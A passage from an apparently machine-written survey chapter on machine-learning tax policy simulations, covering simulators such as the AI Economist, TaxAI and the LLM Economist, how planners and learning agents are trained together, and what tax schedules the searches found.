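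A single firm stands in for all employers. It produces Y = K^α·L^(1−α) from capital K and labour L, and pays a wage equal to what the last unit of labour adds to output. If α is a third and everyone works 10% more, the wage falls by about 3%. If a wealth tax makes households save less, the firm eventually has less capital, which also lowers the wage. The simple Saez formula leaves out both effects. A financial intermediary channels savings to the firm and to the government, which can run up debt.

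The government can tax income, wealth and consumption. Its income tax follows a formula with two adjustable numbers, τ and ξ:

T(i) = i − (1 − τ)·i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

The marginal rate is then 1 − (1 − τ)·i^(−ξ). With ξ = 0, this is a flat tax at rate τ. With τ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.1, the marginal rate is 14% at an income of 0.5, 20% at 1, 25% at 2 and 30% at 4. Two numbers are much easier to search over than seven bracket rates. But under this formula marginal rates can only rise with income throughout, fall throughout or stay flat, so a planner in TaxAI can't choose a schedule with the highest rates on middle incomes, even if that schedule would be best.

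TaxAI also limits what the government and households can observe. The government observes the wage and the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10% and the poorest 50%, but not of the 40% in between. Each household sees the same averages, along with its own savings and productivity. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends TaxAI to study a universal basic income, partly because the simulator can represent people who have limited information and adapt as they go.

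Mi and colleagues calibrated their economy to real data and call it the most realistic simulator for optimal tax policy. The calibration sets the model's parameters, but the households still learn their behaviour from a utility function. In the simulation, households learned to avoid taxes, and rich and poor ones settled on different patterns of work and saving. These patterns seem plausible, but that is not the same as testing them against the behaviour of real people.

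Guo and colleagues built on the same kind of economy to let several governments compete. Each rules its own group of households and sets income and wealth taxes, a level of public spending, and a tax on capital. Public spending reaches households as equal payments. Each government also sees what its rivals did in the previous period. Capital then flows towards low-tax groups. In each period, a group with capital K gains

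−φ·(τ − τ̄)·K

where τ is now its capital tax, τ̄ is the average across groups, and φ controls how easily capital moves. This gives each government a reason to undercut the others, which no single-government simulator can represent.

The flow rule doesn't conserve capital if τ̄ is an unweighted average. Suppose φ = 1, and one group has 100 units of capital and a 20% tax while another has 200 units and a 30% tax. The average is 25%, so the first group gains 5 units and the second loses 10, and 5 units disappear from the economy. An average weighted by each group's capital would make the flows balance. Guo and colleagues' main comparison is between their training method and another algorithm, so it isn't evidence about whether real capital moves like this.

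### Workers made from prompts

In the LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues simulate each worker by giving a language model a short biography and asking how many hours a week, from 0 to 100, that person will work. They don't train a network for the workers. Each of the 100 workers has a fixed skill, and income is skill times hours. Workers can't trade, and they affect one another only through the tax rebate and, in some runs, by voting on who sets the taxes.

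The skills, fitted to census data, reproduce American incomes well when everyone works 40 hours. But some people in the census earn little because they work part time, and this method represents them as full-time workers with low skill. This is a concern for studying how taxes affect hours worked.

The biographies begin with an age, a gender and an occupation, and the language model fills in the rest. Karten and colleagues drew these traits from separate distributions, so the combinations only approximate those found in real people. The biographies also contain opinions about tax. A 32-year-old entrepreneur feels that higher taxes punish success, while a 45-year-old teacher considers them a civic duty. The simulation is supposed to find out how such people respond to tax, but if the entrepreneur works less when rates rise, the model may just be following its instructions.

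In one version of the economy, these opinions enter utility directly. The language model judges whether the worker is satisfied with the tax system, and a dissatisfied worker's utility falls by a fixed penalty. The penalty is large enough that a tax one bracket away from what the worker wants cuts utility by half. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 wants to keep at least 65% of the next dollar and pay under 25% overall. He is satisfied with a marginal rate of 32% and an overall rate of about 22%. If the marginal rate rose to 36%, he would presumably be dissatisfied and incur the whole penalty, though he would lose only four more cents of his next dollar. Real taxpayers might well resent a tax that crosses some threshold, but Karten and colleagues did not measure that resentment when they chose the size of the penalty.

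The prompts steer the workers as well. After a worker tries shorter hours and ends up with lower utility, it reads in the next prompt that its hours were too low and need to increase. This helps the workers find the hours that maximise their utility, but it also means that much of their behaviour comes from the utility formula, as in the AI Economist, and less from what the language model knows about people.

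Asking a language model for every decision is slow. On eight graphics processors, the simulation ran at a quarter of a step per second with 100 workers, so a typical run of 3,000 steps took more than three hours. With 1,000 workers, the same run would take almost 17 hours. Karten and colleagues compared their workers with real people only on the distribution of income, which they had already fitted to real data.

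Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, give such households memories and moods to make them more lifelike. They draw ages from the 2018 US census and fit wages to 2018 tax filings. Each household has a sentiment index, which combines its previous value with the language model's latest view of the economy. If the previous value has a weight of 0.9, a change of outlook takes about seven periods to have half its effect. Low sentiment makes a household spend less and work more, but this response is a fixed rule of the old kind, written into the equations. Liu and colleagues report more realistic movements in inflation and unemployment than earlier simulations produced. However, errors in households' behaviour can cancel out in national totals, and a tax planner needs to know how particular groups respond.

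### What language models do with a windfall

Economists know a good deal about what people do with unexpected money, so a windfall is a useful test of simulated people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 registered businesses. The software tracks every rupee as the agents work shifts, buy food, talk to each other and, if they own a business, set prices and pay wages.

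In nine runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, these recipients still held 96.7% of the money. They had each spent about 200 rupees more than the other 80 agents, or 4% of the grant, a difference that could have been due to chance. Regmi and colleagues put the usual share for human households at 20% to 50%.

The gap is too wide to ignore, though the comparison is slightly biased against the agents. Studies of real households often follow the money for about three months. The agents also may not have had much to buy, since the town mostly sells menu items. The gap is still a problem for tax research because the simulated governments described so far usually return their revenue as cash payments. If agents don't spend the cash, the simulation will miss any effect of redistribution on demand.

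A second experiment varied the number of tourists. With twelve times as many arrivals, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by only 3%, which was indistinguishable from no change. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the items on sale. A tax on business revenue in this town would therefore fall almost entirely on the owners, whereas real owners can pass some of it on by lowering wages or raising prices. Regmi and colleagues concede that menu prices are sticky partly by design. They suggest that prompting owners to remember they can raise wages might change the result, but they didn't test this.

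The choice of language model for the agents' decisions also matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23% and the share of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose by 62%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though six matched pairs of runs could be too few to detect a modest one. This is mildly discouraging for designs like EconAI, where much of the effort went into memory.

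The length of the run also affected the conclusions. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.96 after two simulated weeks, 0.83 after twelve, and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26. A tax study that stopped after two weeks would have found almost no social mobility for taxes to affect.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one town. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bini and colleagues that found systematic biases when language models made choices that depend on preferences, and more rational answers to some questions about beliefs. Responses to taxes depend on how much someone values leisure, which is a preference, so they belong to the less reliable group. Prompting could reduce some of the biases, but making a model more rational doesn't necessarily make it more like a person.

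### Agents fitted to household records

One way to make agents behave more like people is to train them on what people actually did or said. The largest example is the set of 500 million synthetic households in *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each household has 36 characteristics, including income, debts and attitudes, constructed from real survey data. The main experiment drew 12 million households from this set.

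A small language model, trained on 2.9 million examples from consumer finance surveys, chooses for each of these households by scoring a few fixed options, without writing out any reasoning. The 12 million households each made a choice under two conditions. Fourteen graphics processors handled all 24 million choices, along with a year of monthly accounts for each, in just under four hours. That is about 1,700 choices a second, compared with 54 for the LLM Economist with 1,000 workers.

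The choice was between postponing a large purchase and borrowing for some or all of it. In one example, a household earns 6,000 yuan a month, usually spends 5,300, and has 3,000 in cash. It could borrow 20,000 at 5% interest and repay it in 24 instalments. Equal instalments would be about 877 yuan each, 177 more than the household has left over each month. Its cash would run out in the twenty-first month of repayments. But the accounts cover only twelve months, and the household would still have about 1,700 yuan at the end of them, so it would look solvent.

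The 12 million households also don't interact. One family's borrowing doesn't affect another's wages or any prices. In that respect, they resemble an economy less than four agents trading wood do, and a planner couldn't use them to study how the effects of a tax spread from the people who pay it to everyone else.

On survey questions it hadn't seen in training, the model predicted 74.6% of answers correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 71.8%, so knowing about the household added less than three percentage points. The model's lead was wider, at 38.4% to 32.2%, on a measure that gives more credit for getting uncommon answers right. Li and colleagues also compared predictions with the actual annual spending of 1,060 households. The average error was 3.4% smaller than that of a perfectly rational simulated household, and the average forecast was 19.7% too low. That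 test used a larger model than the one that ran the 12 million households.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) connects households of this kind to a full economy. Mi also led TaxAI, but here the researchers trained a neural network to imitate households instead of having them learn from a reward. The data come from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same families several times. The network predicts a household's next spending or working hours from the earlier value, the household's characteristics and what has changed since. The researchers trained it on data from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2024.

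The researchers then placed these households in a conventional model with a firm, a bank and a government. They ran the economy with 512 combinations of settings and kept the one that best matched American output, consumption, debt and other totals from 2015 to 2019. These settings reduced the mismatch by 45% in the runs used for the search, but only 17% in later years.

The headline result is a 94.9% overlap between the simulated and real distributions of household spending. This is less impressive than it sounds because the network starts from what each household was already spending, so a model that predicted no change for anyone would probably overlap a lot too.

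Predicting changes is harder, and it matters more for tax. Mi and colleagues divide the typical error by how much the changes vary, so predicting the average change for every household would score 1. Their network scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours, which means it explained about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% in hours changes. Some of the rest must be noise that no model could predict. The network also produces too few people without jobs. About 24% of people in the test data reported zero hours, but only 7% of the predictions were zero or below. A planner using these households would have trouble studying any tax or benefit that affects whether people work at all.

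The simulated economy as a whole predicts totals more accurately. Its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. It missed the 2020 downturn, as nothing in the earlier data pointed to a pandemic. When the researchers cut everyone's working hours by 8% for 2020, simulated output fell by 3.3% that year and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, compared with actual growth of 6.1%.

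Mi and colleagues also compared their economy with an established life-cycle model from 1999. In that model, a burst of government borrowing raises consumption at first but leaves the country with less productive capital. Consumption rose in both models. By 2020, productive capital had fallen by 1.5% in the older model while it hadn't changed in the new one. No real data exist for that experiment to show which result is right.

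The Lucas critique applies to these households much as it does to agents with fixed rules, because the network doesn't change when a planner tries new taxes. Training the network on changes as well as levels should help with modest reforms. But it has to extrapolate for a top rate like Diamond and Saez's 73%, because no household in the survey faced a rate near that.

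## Training the agents and the planner together

Agents that learn from a reward can adapt to any tax the planner tries, which is the main reason for using them. But this also makes the search for a good tax unstable, because the planner has to learn from agents that are still learning.

### A problem inside a problem

The planner's task is to choose the tax schedule τ that maximises

W(τ, b*(τ))

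where W is social welfare and b*(τ) is the behaviour that the agents settle into under τ. As in any Stackelberg equilibrium, that behaviour has to meet the condition that no agent could do better by changing it. Zheng and colleagues call the choice of tax the outer level and the agents' learning the inner level. They argue that training becomes unstable to the extent that the agents fall short of that condition.

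Scoring a tax schedule properly requires training the agents under it until they stop improving. Gather-Trade-Build has seven brackets with 21 possible rates each, which gives about 1.8 billion schedules, too many to score this way. A shortcut is to train the agents and the planner at the same time.

The two-person economy used earlier to compare objectives shows how this can go wrong. With no tax, the two people earn 1 and 9 coins. Suppose the planner is maximising the poorer person's consumption and learns faster than the agents. While they still earn 1 and 9 coins, a tax at rate τ leaves the poorer person with 1 + 4τ coins, so the planner keeps raising the rate towards 100%. Then the agents adapt and stop working. With both incomes at zero, the poorer person gets nothing at any rate the planner tries next, so nothing leads it to lower the rate. The best rate was 37.5%, which would have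 given the poorer person 1.56 coins.

In practice, the agents and the planner also try random actions during training. If welfare falls, the planner can't easily distinguish the effect of its last tax from the effect of an agent's random action.

### Why untrained agents give up

The search can fail because of the agents alone. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build has 50 possible actions: 44 offers to buy or sell, four moves, building a house and doing nothing. Every action except doing nothing costs labour, and few bring in any coins. An untrained agent acts at random, so it works almost constantly and earns very little, and the quickest way for it to improve is to do nothing.

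An agent that has stopped moving will probably stay stopped, because the training method learns only from its recent actions, so it never finds out that building is rewarded. High taxes make the problem worse by taking away most of the reward when an agent happens to build something early in training.

Policymakers can fall into a similar trap. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an "inaction ravine" for language models that steer a simulated economy. An intervention's downsides count against the model immediately, but its benefits may take several quarters to arrive, so doing little looks safest.

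### The 2022 remedy

Zheng and colleagues dealt with these problems mainly by controlling what the agents and the planner face at each stage of training. The learning method is fairly standard. All the agents share one neural network, which learns from every agent's experience and turns each agent's observations into a probability for each action. The agents can still behave differently because their inputs differ and each has its own memory. The planner has a separate network, with one output for each tax bracket.

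Both networks learn by policy gradients. If θ stands for a network's adjustable weights and π(a | o; θ) for the probability it gives to action a after observation o, each update changes the weights in proportion to

E[ Σ R_t · ∇ log π(a_t | o_t; θ) ]

where R_t is the discounted reward that followed action a_t, and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that action more likely. In practice, the method compares R_t with a running estimate of what the network usually gets. The version that Zheng and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, also limits how far one update can move the network.

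In each round of training, 30 copies of the economy run for 200 steps each. With four agents per copy, this produces 24,000 agent actions but only 60 tax decisions, since the planner sets rates once every 100 steps. The agents' network then gets about 40 updates and the planner's gets four. So the agents learn from far more experience than the planner does, even before any special precautions.

There are three of those precautions, and each one starts with an easy version of the problem:

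1. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes. Labour costs start low and rise gradually, so beginners can learn to gather, trade and build before effort becomes expensive.
2. Taxes then begin, and training continues for another billion steps. A cap on the marginal rates starts low and rises, which prevents the planner from wiping out the agents' earnings while it is still experimenting.
3. Early in this second phase, the planner has to set its rates almost at random.

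As a third precaution, Zheng and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a network's choices are, to the planner's training objective. The bonus is large at first, so the planner gains more from being unpredictable than from raising welfare, and then it shrinks. The planner has 22 settings for each bracket, counting the option to leave the rate unchanged. Its entropy for a bracket is 3.09 if it chooses evenly among them, 0.63 if it puts 90% of the probability on one setting and spreads the rest evenly, and zero if it always picks the same setting.

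Random taxes also solve the problem in the two-person example. The agents can see the current rates, so under random taxes their network learns to respond to many schedules. When the planner later tries a new rate, the agents adjust without retraining, and the planner's reward already includes their reaction. In that reward, the poorer person's consumption is (1 − τ)(1 + 4τ), which peaks at τ = 37.5%, instead of 1 + 4τ, which keeps rising with τ.

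The planner began to optimise at roughly 30 million steps, presumably counted from the start of the taxes, since the tax-free phase alone lasts longer than that. Welfare fell until then, as random taxes came in, and rose afterwards. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the entropy bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve because it was learning from agents that still behaved badly.

The remedy works well but doesn't fully solve the problem. Welfare still swung widely early in training. Zheng and colleagues also chose the timing of the three precautions partly by hand, and the same timing may not suit a different economy.

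### Searching with a language model

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes, including the market and agents' holdings, with a constant. The planner performed just as well. The finding rests on three training runs, but it suggests that the best policy in Gather-Trade-Build doesn't need to react to events. If so, the task is to find a handful of fixed numbers, and training a whole network is a roundabout way to do that.

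Gasztowtt and colleagues instead have a language model choose the policy's numbers directly. They give it a description of the situation and a list of the policies tried so far with their results, and it proposes the next policy. The agents then retrain under that policy, and the researchers measure the outcome and add it to the next prompt. The language model's weights never change. In the two larger games, the researchers reset the agents before each trial to the same starting point, which they created by training the agents first without intervention and then under 27 different policies. Training under these varied policies serves the same purpose as the AI Economist's random taxes.

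The test games were much simpler than a tax economy. In one, seven agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough apples remain nearby, and the planner taxes heavy pickers. GPT-4o mini settled on a policy after about 36,000 steps of evaluation, compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist's method. Their final scores were similar, at 46.4 for GPT-4o mini and 44.7 for the AI Economist's method. Each evaluation run lasted 1,000 steps, and GPT-4o mini needed three runs per policy to average out the noise, so it tried about 12 policies, compared with nearly a thousand for the AI Economist's method.

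Those figures exclude the five runs used to retrain the agents for each policy. Including them widens the gap to about 96 runs versus 5,900.

The language models did worse in a second game, where apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The AI Economist's method scored 43.9 and the better language model 39.2. The solution was to pay agents generously for cleaning, but the language models often set the payment too low. Gasztowtt and colleagues noticed that the models generally tended to make small adjustments to earlier answers and get stuck. This would be a serious weakness in a tax study if the best tax schedule were far from the familiar ones.

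Performance also dropped in every game when the prompt left out the description of the situation, so the language models must have been using knowledge from their training. This saves time when the knowledge is right, but the planner might also start from whatever tax rates appeared most often in its training data.

### How long the agents need

Since the LLM Economist runs entirely on prompts, Karten and colleagues can't use an entropy bonus or rely on a network that has already practised under random taxes. Instead, they make the planner wait. It proposes a schedule, the workers adjust their hours for one tax year, and only then can it propose another. They tested several lengths of tax year, and their table gives each result as a share of the best achievable welfare:

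| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years in the run (calculated) | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

In the study's text, the two shortest lengths are 5 and 10 steps, not 8 and 16. The results for these lengths are below 65% in both versions, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

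A bigger concern is that the runs with longer tax years were also longer overall, which gave the workers more total experience. Either the longer years or the extra experience could have made the difference. More training for the planner can't be the whole explanation, because it proposed only about 23 schedules with 256-step years and reached 90%, while with 8-step years it proposed about 39 and reached 62%. Running all five year lengths for the same number of tax years, and again for the same number of steps, would help separate the effects of year length and worker experience.

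Karten and colleagues also tested two sentences in the planner's prompt, one encouraging it to try different rates and the other telling it to settle on the schedule that has worked best. With both, the planner reached 84.9% of the best welfare. Without the first it reached 77.9%, and without the second, 63.0%. The test probably used 64-step years, since the score for that length is also 84.9%. Settling probably matters so much because the run is short, and a planner with about 30 attempts does worse if it spends the last ones on guesses.

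The choice of language model also affected the result. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model used in the main experiments, reached 90.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. A current model might well do better than these older ones, but only slightly, so this economy is probably too easy a test to distinguish between good planners.

### Learning to predict the agents

Another way to save effort is to train a model of how the agents respond, then use it to train the planner. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, for agents who differ in ways the planner can't see, such as their skill at building.

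Their method starts by recording runs of the actual simulation. One network takes a complete run as input and assigns each agent a hidden trait. A second network uses those traits, the current situation and the tax to predict what happens next. The two networks train together, so the first learns to assign traits that make the second's predictions more accurate, without needing labels for the traits.

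During a live run, the planner doesn't have the complete record, so a third network learns to estimate the same traits from the run so far. The planner then trains with PPO on a mixture of recorded runs and imagined ones, in which the predictor replaces the economy.

In the four-agent version of Gather-Trade-Build, Zhang and colleagues report that their method did better than ordinary PPO or a predictor without traits, but they used only three training runs per method. They give more detailed numbers for a different task, choosing where to put public facilities for 32 agents. Their method reached a target score in about 275,000 steps, compared with about 354,000 for PPO. This 22% reduction is small compared with the reductions that language models achieved in the apple game.

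The theory behind the predictor assumes that an agent with a given trait always responds to a given policy in the same way. This was true in the facility task, where the agents followed fixed rules. In the tax task the agents were still learning, so a predictor trained on their earlier behaviour could be out of date by the time the planner used it. The Lucas critique therefore applies inside the simulation too. Retraining the predictor every round should limit the damage, but the planner's imagined runs last 1,000 steps, long enough for small errors to build up.

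The predicted traits may also be less meaningful than they look. In a third task, about forming teams, the trait network often confused one type of agent with another. Late in a run, an agent's recent movements were enough to predict what it would do, so knowing its type added little. Zhang and colleagues got much clearer traits by training the network only on the opening moments, when the agents' positions revealed almost nothing about what they would do.

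### Several governments learning at once

The search becomes harder when governments compete, because each one has to learn while its own households and its rivals are also changing. Guo and colleagues adapted two of the earlier ideas to this problem in 2026.

In the first, called hierarchical sampling, households make decisions at every step, but a government has to keep its policy fixed for several steps, much like the LLM Economist's tax year, so it can see how households respond before it acts again. The households also receive the government's latest decision as an input, as the AI Economist's agents do.

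The second is a curriculum, but one that phases in competition instead of labour costs or taxes. The capital-mobility parameter φ follows the rule

φ = min(0.001 × episode, 1)

where an episode is one complete run of the economy. Capital hardly moves at first, and it reaches full mobility after 1,000 episodes. Within each episode, the method first switches competition off and trains every government with its own households. Then it freezes what they have learned, sets φ to its current value, and trains the governments against each other.

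Each government predicts how well it will do by adding two estimates, one for its own group and one for its position among its rivals. The first estimate uses the households' average behaviour instead of each household's actions, which keeps the calculation manageable when there are many households.

In evaluation runs with five groups, economies under this method always survived to the 300-year limit. Under the three algorithms that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, some economies broke down early, so average survival ranged from 276 to 297 years. But the new method produced the lowest output of the four. Because the comparison was between complete methods, it doesn't show whether the sampling or the curriculum contributed more to the results.

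### Signs that a search has failed

A smooth training curve is weak evidence that the planner has found the best tax, because welfare can also level off when the agents have given up or the planner has stopped trying anything new. In the river game, Gasztowtt and colleagues tested MetaGrad, a 2022 method that calculates how the planner's choices affect the agents' learning. At most settings, its incentives led the agents to settle early into fixed behaviour. Changes in the incentives then had almost no effect on what the agents did, so the method had almost nothing to learn from and its incentives only drifted slightly.

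The most direct test of the inner level is whether any agent could still do better. Researchers can fix the final tax and the behaviour of all agents but one, train that agent further from several starting points, and measure how much its utility rises. If it rises a lot, the planner has been optimising the tax for agents who weren't acting in their own interest. The main text of the AI Economist reports no such test. Karten and colleagues used a weaker one, tracking the average change in workers' utility from one step to the next, which started above 2,000 units after a new tax and fell to noise within 120 steps. However, the average could be near zero because some workers' gains offset others' losses, and workers whose behaviour has stopped changing may have settled on a poor strategy.

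Even a small gain in utility can matter, because near the peak a change in work affects utility much less than it affects tax revenue. In the two-person economy with a tax of 37.5%, the richer person does best by working 1.875 units. If they have learned to work only 1.5, their utility, leaving the rebate aside, is just 4% below its maximum, which many researchers would accept as close enough. But their income, and the tax they pay on it, is 20% too low. It would therefore be wise to check how much agents' incomes, as well as their utility, change with further training.

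Repeating the search with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events, shows whether the result depends on luck. Zheng and colleagues trained their planner five or ten times in each setting and measured the distance between the resulting schedules. The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. If these are Euclidean distances across the seven tax rates, 0.15 is equivalent to a gap of about six percentage points in every bracket. That is reasonably consistent, but every run used the same precautions, so they could all have ended up at the same mediocre schedule.

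Guo and colleagues report results from evaluating the trained policies with 20 seeds. These show how much a policy's results vary from run to run, but not whether training again would lead to the same policy.

Finally, the planner may have settled on a tax schedule too early. The simplest check is to change each bracket's rate slightly, let the agents adjust, and see if welfare goes up. When Karten and colleagues searched a grid of schedules around their planner's choice in the seven-bracket economy, they found one that scored 10% higher. A local search can miss a better schedule far from the planner's choice, so it also helps to restart the planner from very different taxes.

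Comparing the trained planner with a simple method is also worthwhile. Gasztowtt and colleagues tested a method that usually repeats the best policy found so far and sometimes tries another at random. It matched or beat the AI Economist's method in two of their three games. If a tax study's planner can't beat this simple method with the same number of trials, its elaborate training has probably added nothing.

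## What the searches found under different objectives

The best-known result in this field is that the AI Economist's planner beat the Saez tax by 12%. The significance of that margin depends on the planner's objective, how the simulated economy worked, and how strong a version of the Saez tax was used as the baseline. The baseline tax is the easiest of these to overlook, but it matters because almost any planner looks good against a tax that suits the economy badly.

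### A test with a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy simple enough for the Saez formula to hold. Each of 100 agents has a fixed hourly wage and chooses once how much to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. The planner sets the tax rates beforehand to maximise utility weighted by inverse income. If two-level learning works, the planner should end up close to the Saez tax without using the formula.

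Over five training runs, the two sets of rates were very similar, and the difference in welfare wasn't statistically significant. The simplified US schedule and the absence of tax both did substantially worse. This is reassuring about the search method, but it tests the method only where the best tax is already known. There is no known best tax to check the planner against once agents trade and plan ahead.

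### Gains in the trading economy

In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner beat the Saez tax on both objectives. With four agents, it scored about 8% higher on weighted utility and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the leads were 2% and 8.6%. These figures come from ten training runs each on a map with four connected areas. Zheng and colleagues also tried four maps where water cuts some of the ten agents off from the only source of wood. The planner had the highest average score on all four. All its leads were statistically significant except the one over the US schedule, on equality times productivity, on one of the divided maps.

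Statistical significance here means that a gap is larger than the variation between training runs would explain. It doesn't make a 2% gain large.

The planner's leads were smaller with ten agents than with four, and they might keep shrinking as the population grows, though two population sizes are too few to tell. With four agents, the planner can come close to setting a separate tax for each one, which gets harder with more agents.

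The results also differed between versions of the study. In their 2020 report, Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% gain over the Saez tax, and their planner set a higher top rate than either the Saez or the US schedule. In the 2022 study, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes.

### An irregular schedule

With four agents, the planner's average schedule in the 2022 paper has its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 coins and from 160 to 510. By contrast, the US rates rise with income and the Saez rates in this economy fall.

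Part of this pattern makes sense, because the planner can raise money from the richest agent without discouraging that agent much. Suppose the rate between 39 and 160 coins is 50%. An agent who earns 300 coins pays 60.5 coins on that slice of income, but the agent's next coin falls in a bracket with a low rate, so the agent still has a good reason to build another house. The tax does discourage agents whose incomes end in the middle range, but a four-agent economy may have very few of them.

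The planner's taxes transferred 46% more from the most skilled agent to the others than the other taxes did, and the least skilled agents earned 9% more from trading. There were 92% fewer incomes above 510 coins and at least 64% more between 204 and 510 coins.

With four agents, the planner chose similar schedules for both objectives. With ten, the schedules diverged, especially between 9 and 160 coins, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. The lower rates are consistent with the earlier cloning example, though the larger map and the different mix of skills could also have contributed.

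The planner's tax schedule also depended on geography. On the divided maps, under equality times productivity, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less heavily than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents lived on the side with wood. When they lived on the other side, it taxed the higher incomes more heavily. Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules, and they treat the differences as a sign that the method adapts. That seems fair, but it also means that the shape of any one schedule is specific to one map and doesn't support general advice such as "tax the middle hardest."

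### Shifting income between years

High earners learned to exploit schedules like this one by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. They paid less total tax than if they had earned the same average amount every year. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming. It differs from evasion because agents in this simulation can choose when to earn income but can't hide it.

An invented example shows how bunching income into one year can reduce an agent's tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins earned in a year and 10% above that. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins a year, or 160 in total. If the same agent earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, it pays 80 coins on the first 160 and 16 on the rest, for a total of 96. Bunching therefore saves the agent 64 coins in tax. If four agents share the revenue equally,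 each gets 16 fewer coins in rebates, so the agent who bunches gains 48 coins overall and the other three lose 16 each.

If the two rates are swapped, an agent that earns 160 coins a year pays 32 coins in tax in total, while one that bunches its income pays 96. A steady income is therefore taxed less when marginal rates rise with income, and an uneven income is taxed less when they fall. This is consistent with the results, in which the agents didn't game the US schedule, whose rates only rise.

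Of all the taxes tested, the planner's lost the most revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most. It therefore kept its advantage in the trading economy despite a known loophole. The loophole would be harder to accept in a real economy, because a business owner can often choose when to take income and a salaried nurse usually can't. Taxing average income over several years would remove most of the benefit of bunching income into particular years, but this planner could only set annual rates.

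### How a high tax bracket reaches the poor

The second finding is that the incomes of the two least skilled agents fall when the tax rate rises in the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, which only the most skilled of the four agents reaches.

Taxing the most skilled agent affects the gatherers through trade, because that agent earns money by buying wood and stone and turning them into houses. Suppose a house sells for 30 coins and the agent wants at least 10 coins for the work of building it. With no tax, it will pay up to 20 coins for the materials, or 10 for each unit. If a tax takes half of each additional coin it earns, it needs a profit of 20 coins before tax to keep 10, so it will pay only up to 10 coins for the materials, or 5 for each unit. The tax halves the most that the builder will pay the gatherers for wood. In the simulation, Zheng and colleagues found that both the average price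 and the volume of trade fell as the tax rate rose.

The Saez formula assumes that knock-on effects like this don't occur. This omission makes high tax rates at the top look better than they are, and it is serious here because both of the planner's objectives give the poorest agents the most weight.

The same thing could happen in a real economy, but the size of the effect would depend on how many other customers sellers have. One builder may be most of the gatherers' market in a four-agent simulation, while a carpenter in a large city can usually find another client.

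### Why an elasticity of 3 worked best

The Saez formula requires an elasticity, and Zheng and colleagues obtained one in two ways. First, roughly as an economist would, they trained agents under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income under each, and fitted a line to the logarithm of income against the logarithm of the share agents keep after tax. The slope was the elasticity of 0.87 mentioned earlier.

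They then ignored the estimate and tried many elasticities in the formula, training the agents to convergence under each resulting tax. An elasticity of about 3 gave the highest welfare under both objectives.

The difference in elasticity has a large effect on the top tax rate. If the welfare weight on top earners is zero and the distribution term a is 1.5, the value Diamond and Saez used for the richest Americans, the top rate is 43% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 18% with an elasticity of 3.

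Zheng and colleagues identify the interactions between agents as a key reason for the mismatch. The formula doesn't account for the harm that a high top rate does to gatherers, so it gives rates that are too high, and it gives lower ones only if people are assumed to respond more strongly than they do. The regression couldn't have picked up this harm, because when the price of wood falls, the gatherer loses exactly what the builder saves and total income stays the same.

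The formula's other simplifications, such as ignoring income that moves between years, might also contribute. Whatever the causes, 3 is the setting at which an ill-fitting formula performs best, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement of how these agents behave.

The Saez baseline is stronger in one respect than it first appears, because no real government could try a dozen elasticities on its population and keep the best. The planner therefore beat a better version of the Saez tax than officials could have computed from the data. A less careful study might have used 0.87 and reported a larger gain.

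The Saez tax is a weak baseline in other respects. The researchers could adjust one number in it, while the planner could adjust seven rates. The formula also gives unusual results in this economy because the simulation caps skill, so there are few very high incomes. For the top bracket, a is the average income in the bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the cutoff of 510 coins. If the average is 1,530 coins, a is 1.5. If the average is 600, a is 6.7, and with an elasticity of 3 the top rate drops from 18% to 5%. The "Saez tax" in Gather-Trade-Build therefore has rates that fall as income rises, whereas Diamond and Saez used the same formula to argue for rates that rise with income in the United States.

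A stricter test would compare the planner with the best set of seven fixed rates that a simple search could find using the same amount of computing. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the planner does just as well without observing the economy, which suggests that such a schedule might come very close to matching it. Until someone runs that comparison, we know only that the planner has a 12% lead over the best tax of one particular form.

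### A benchmark built from the planner's own answer

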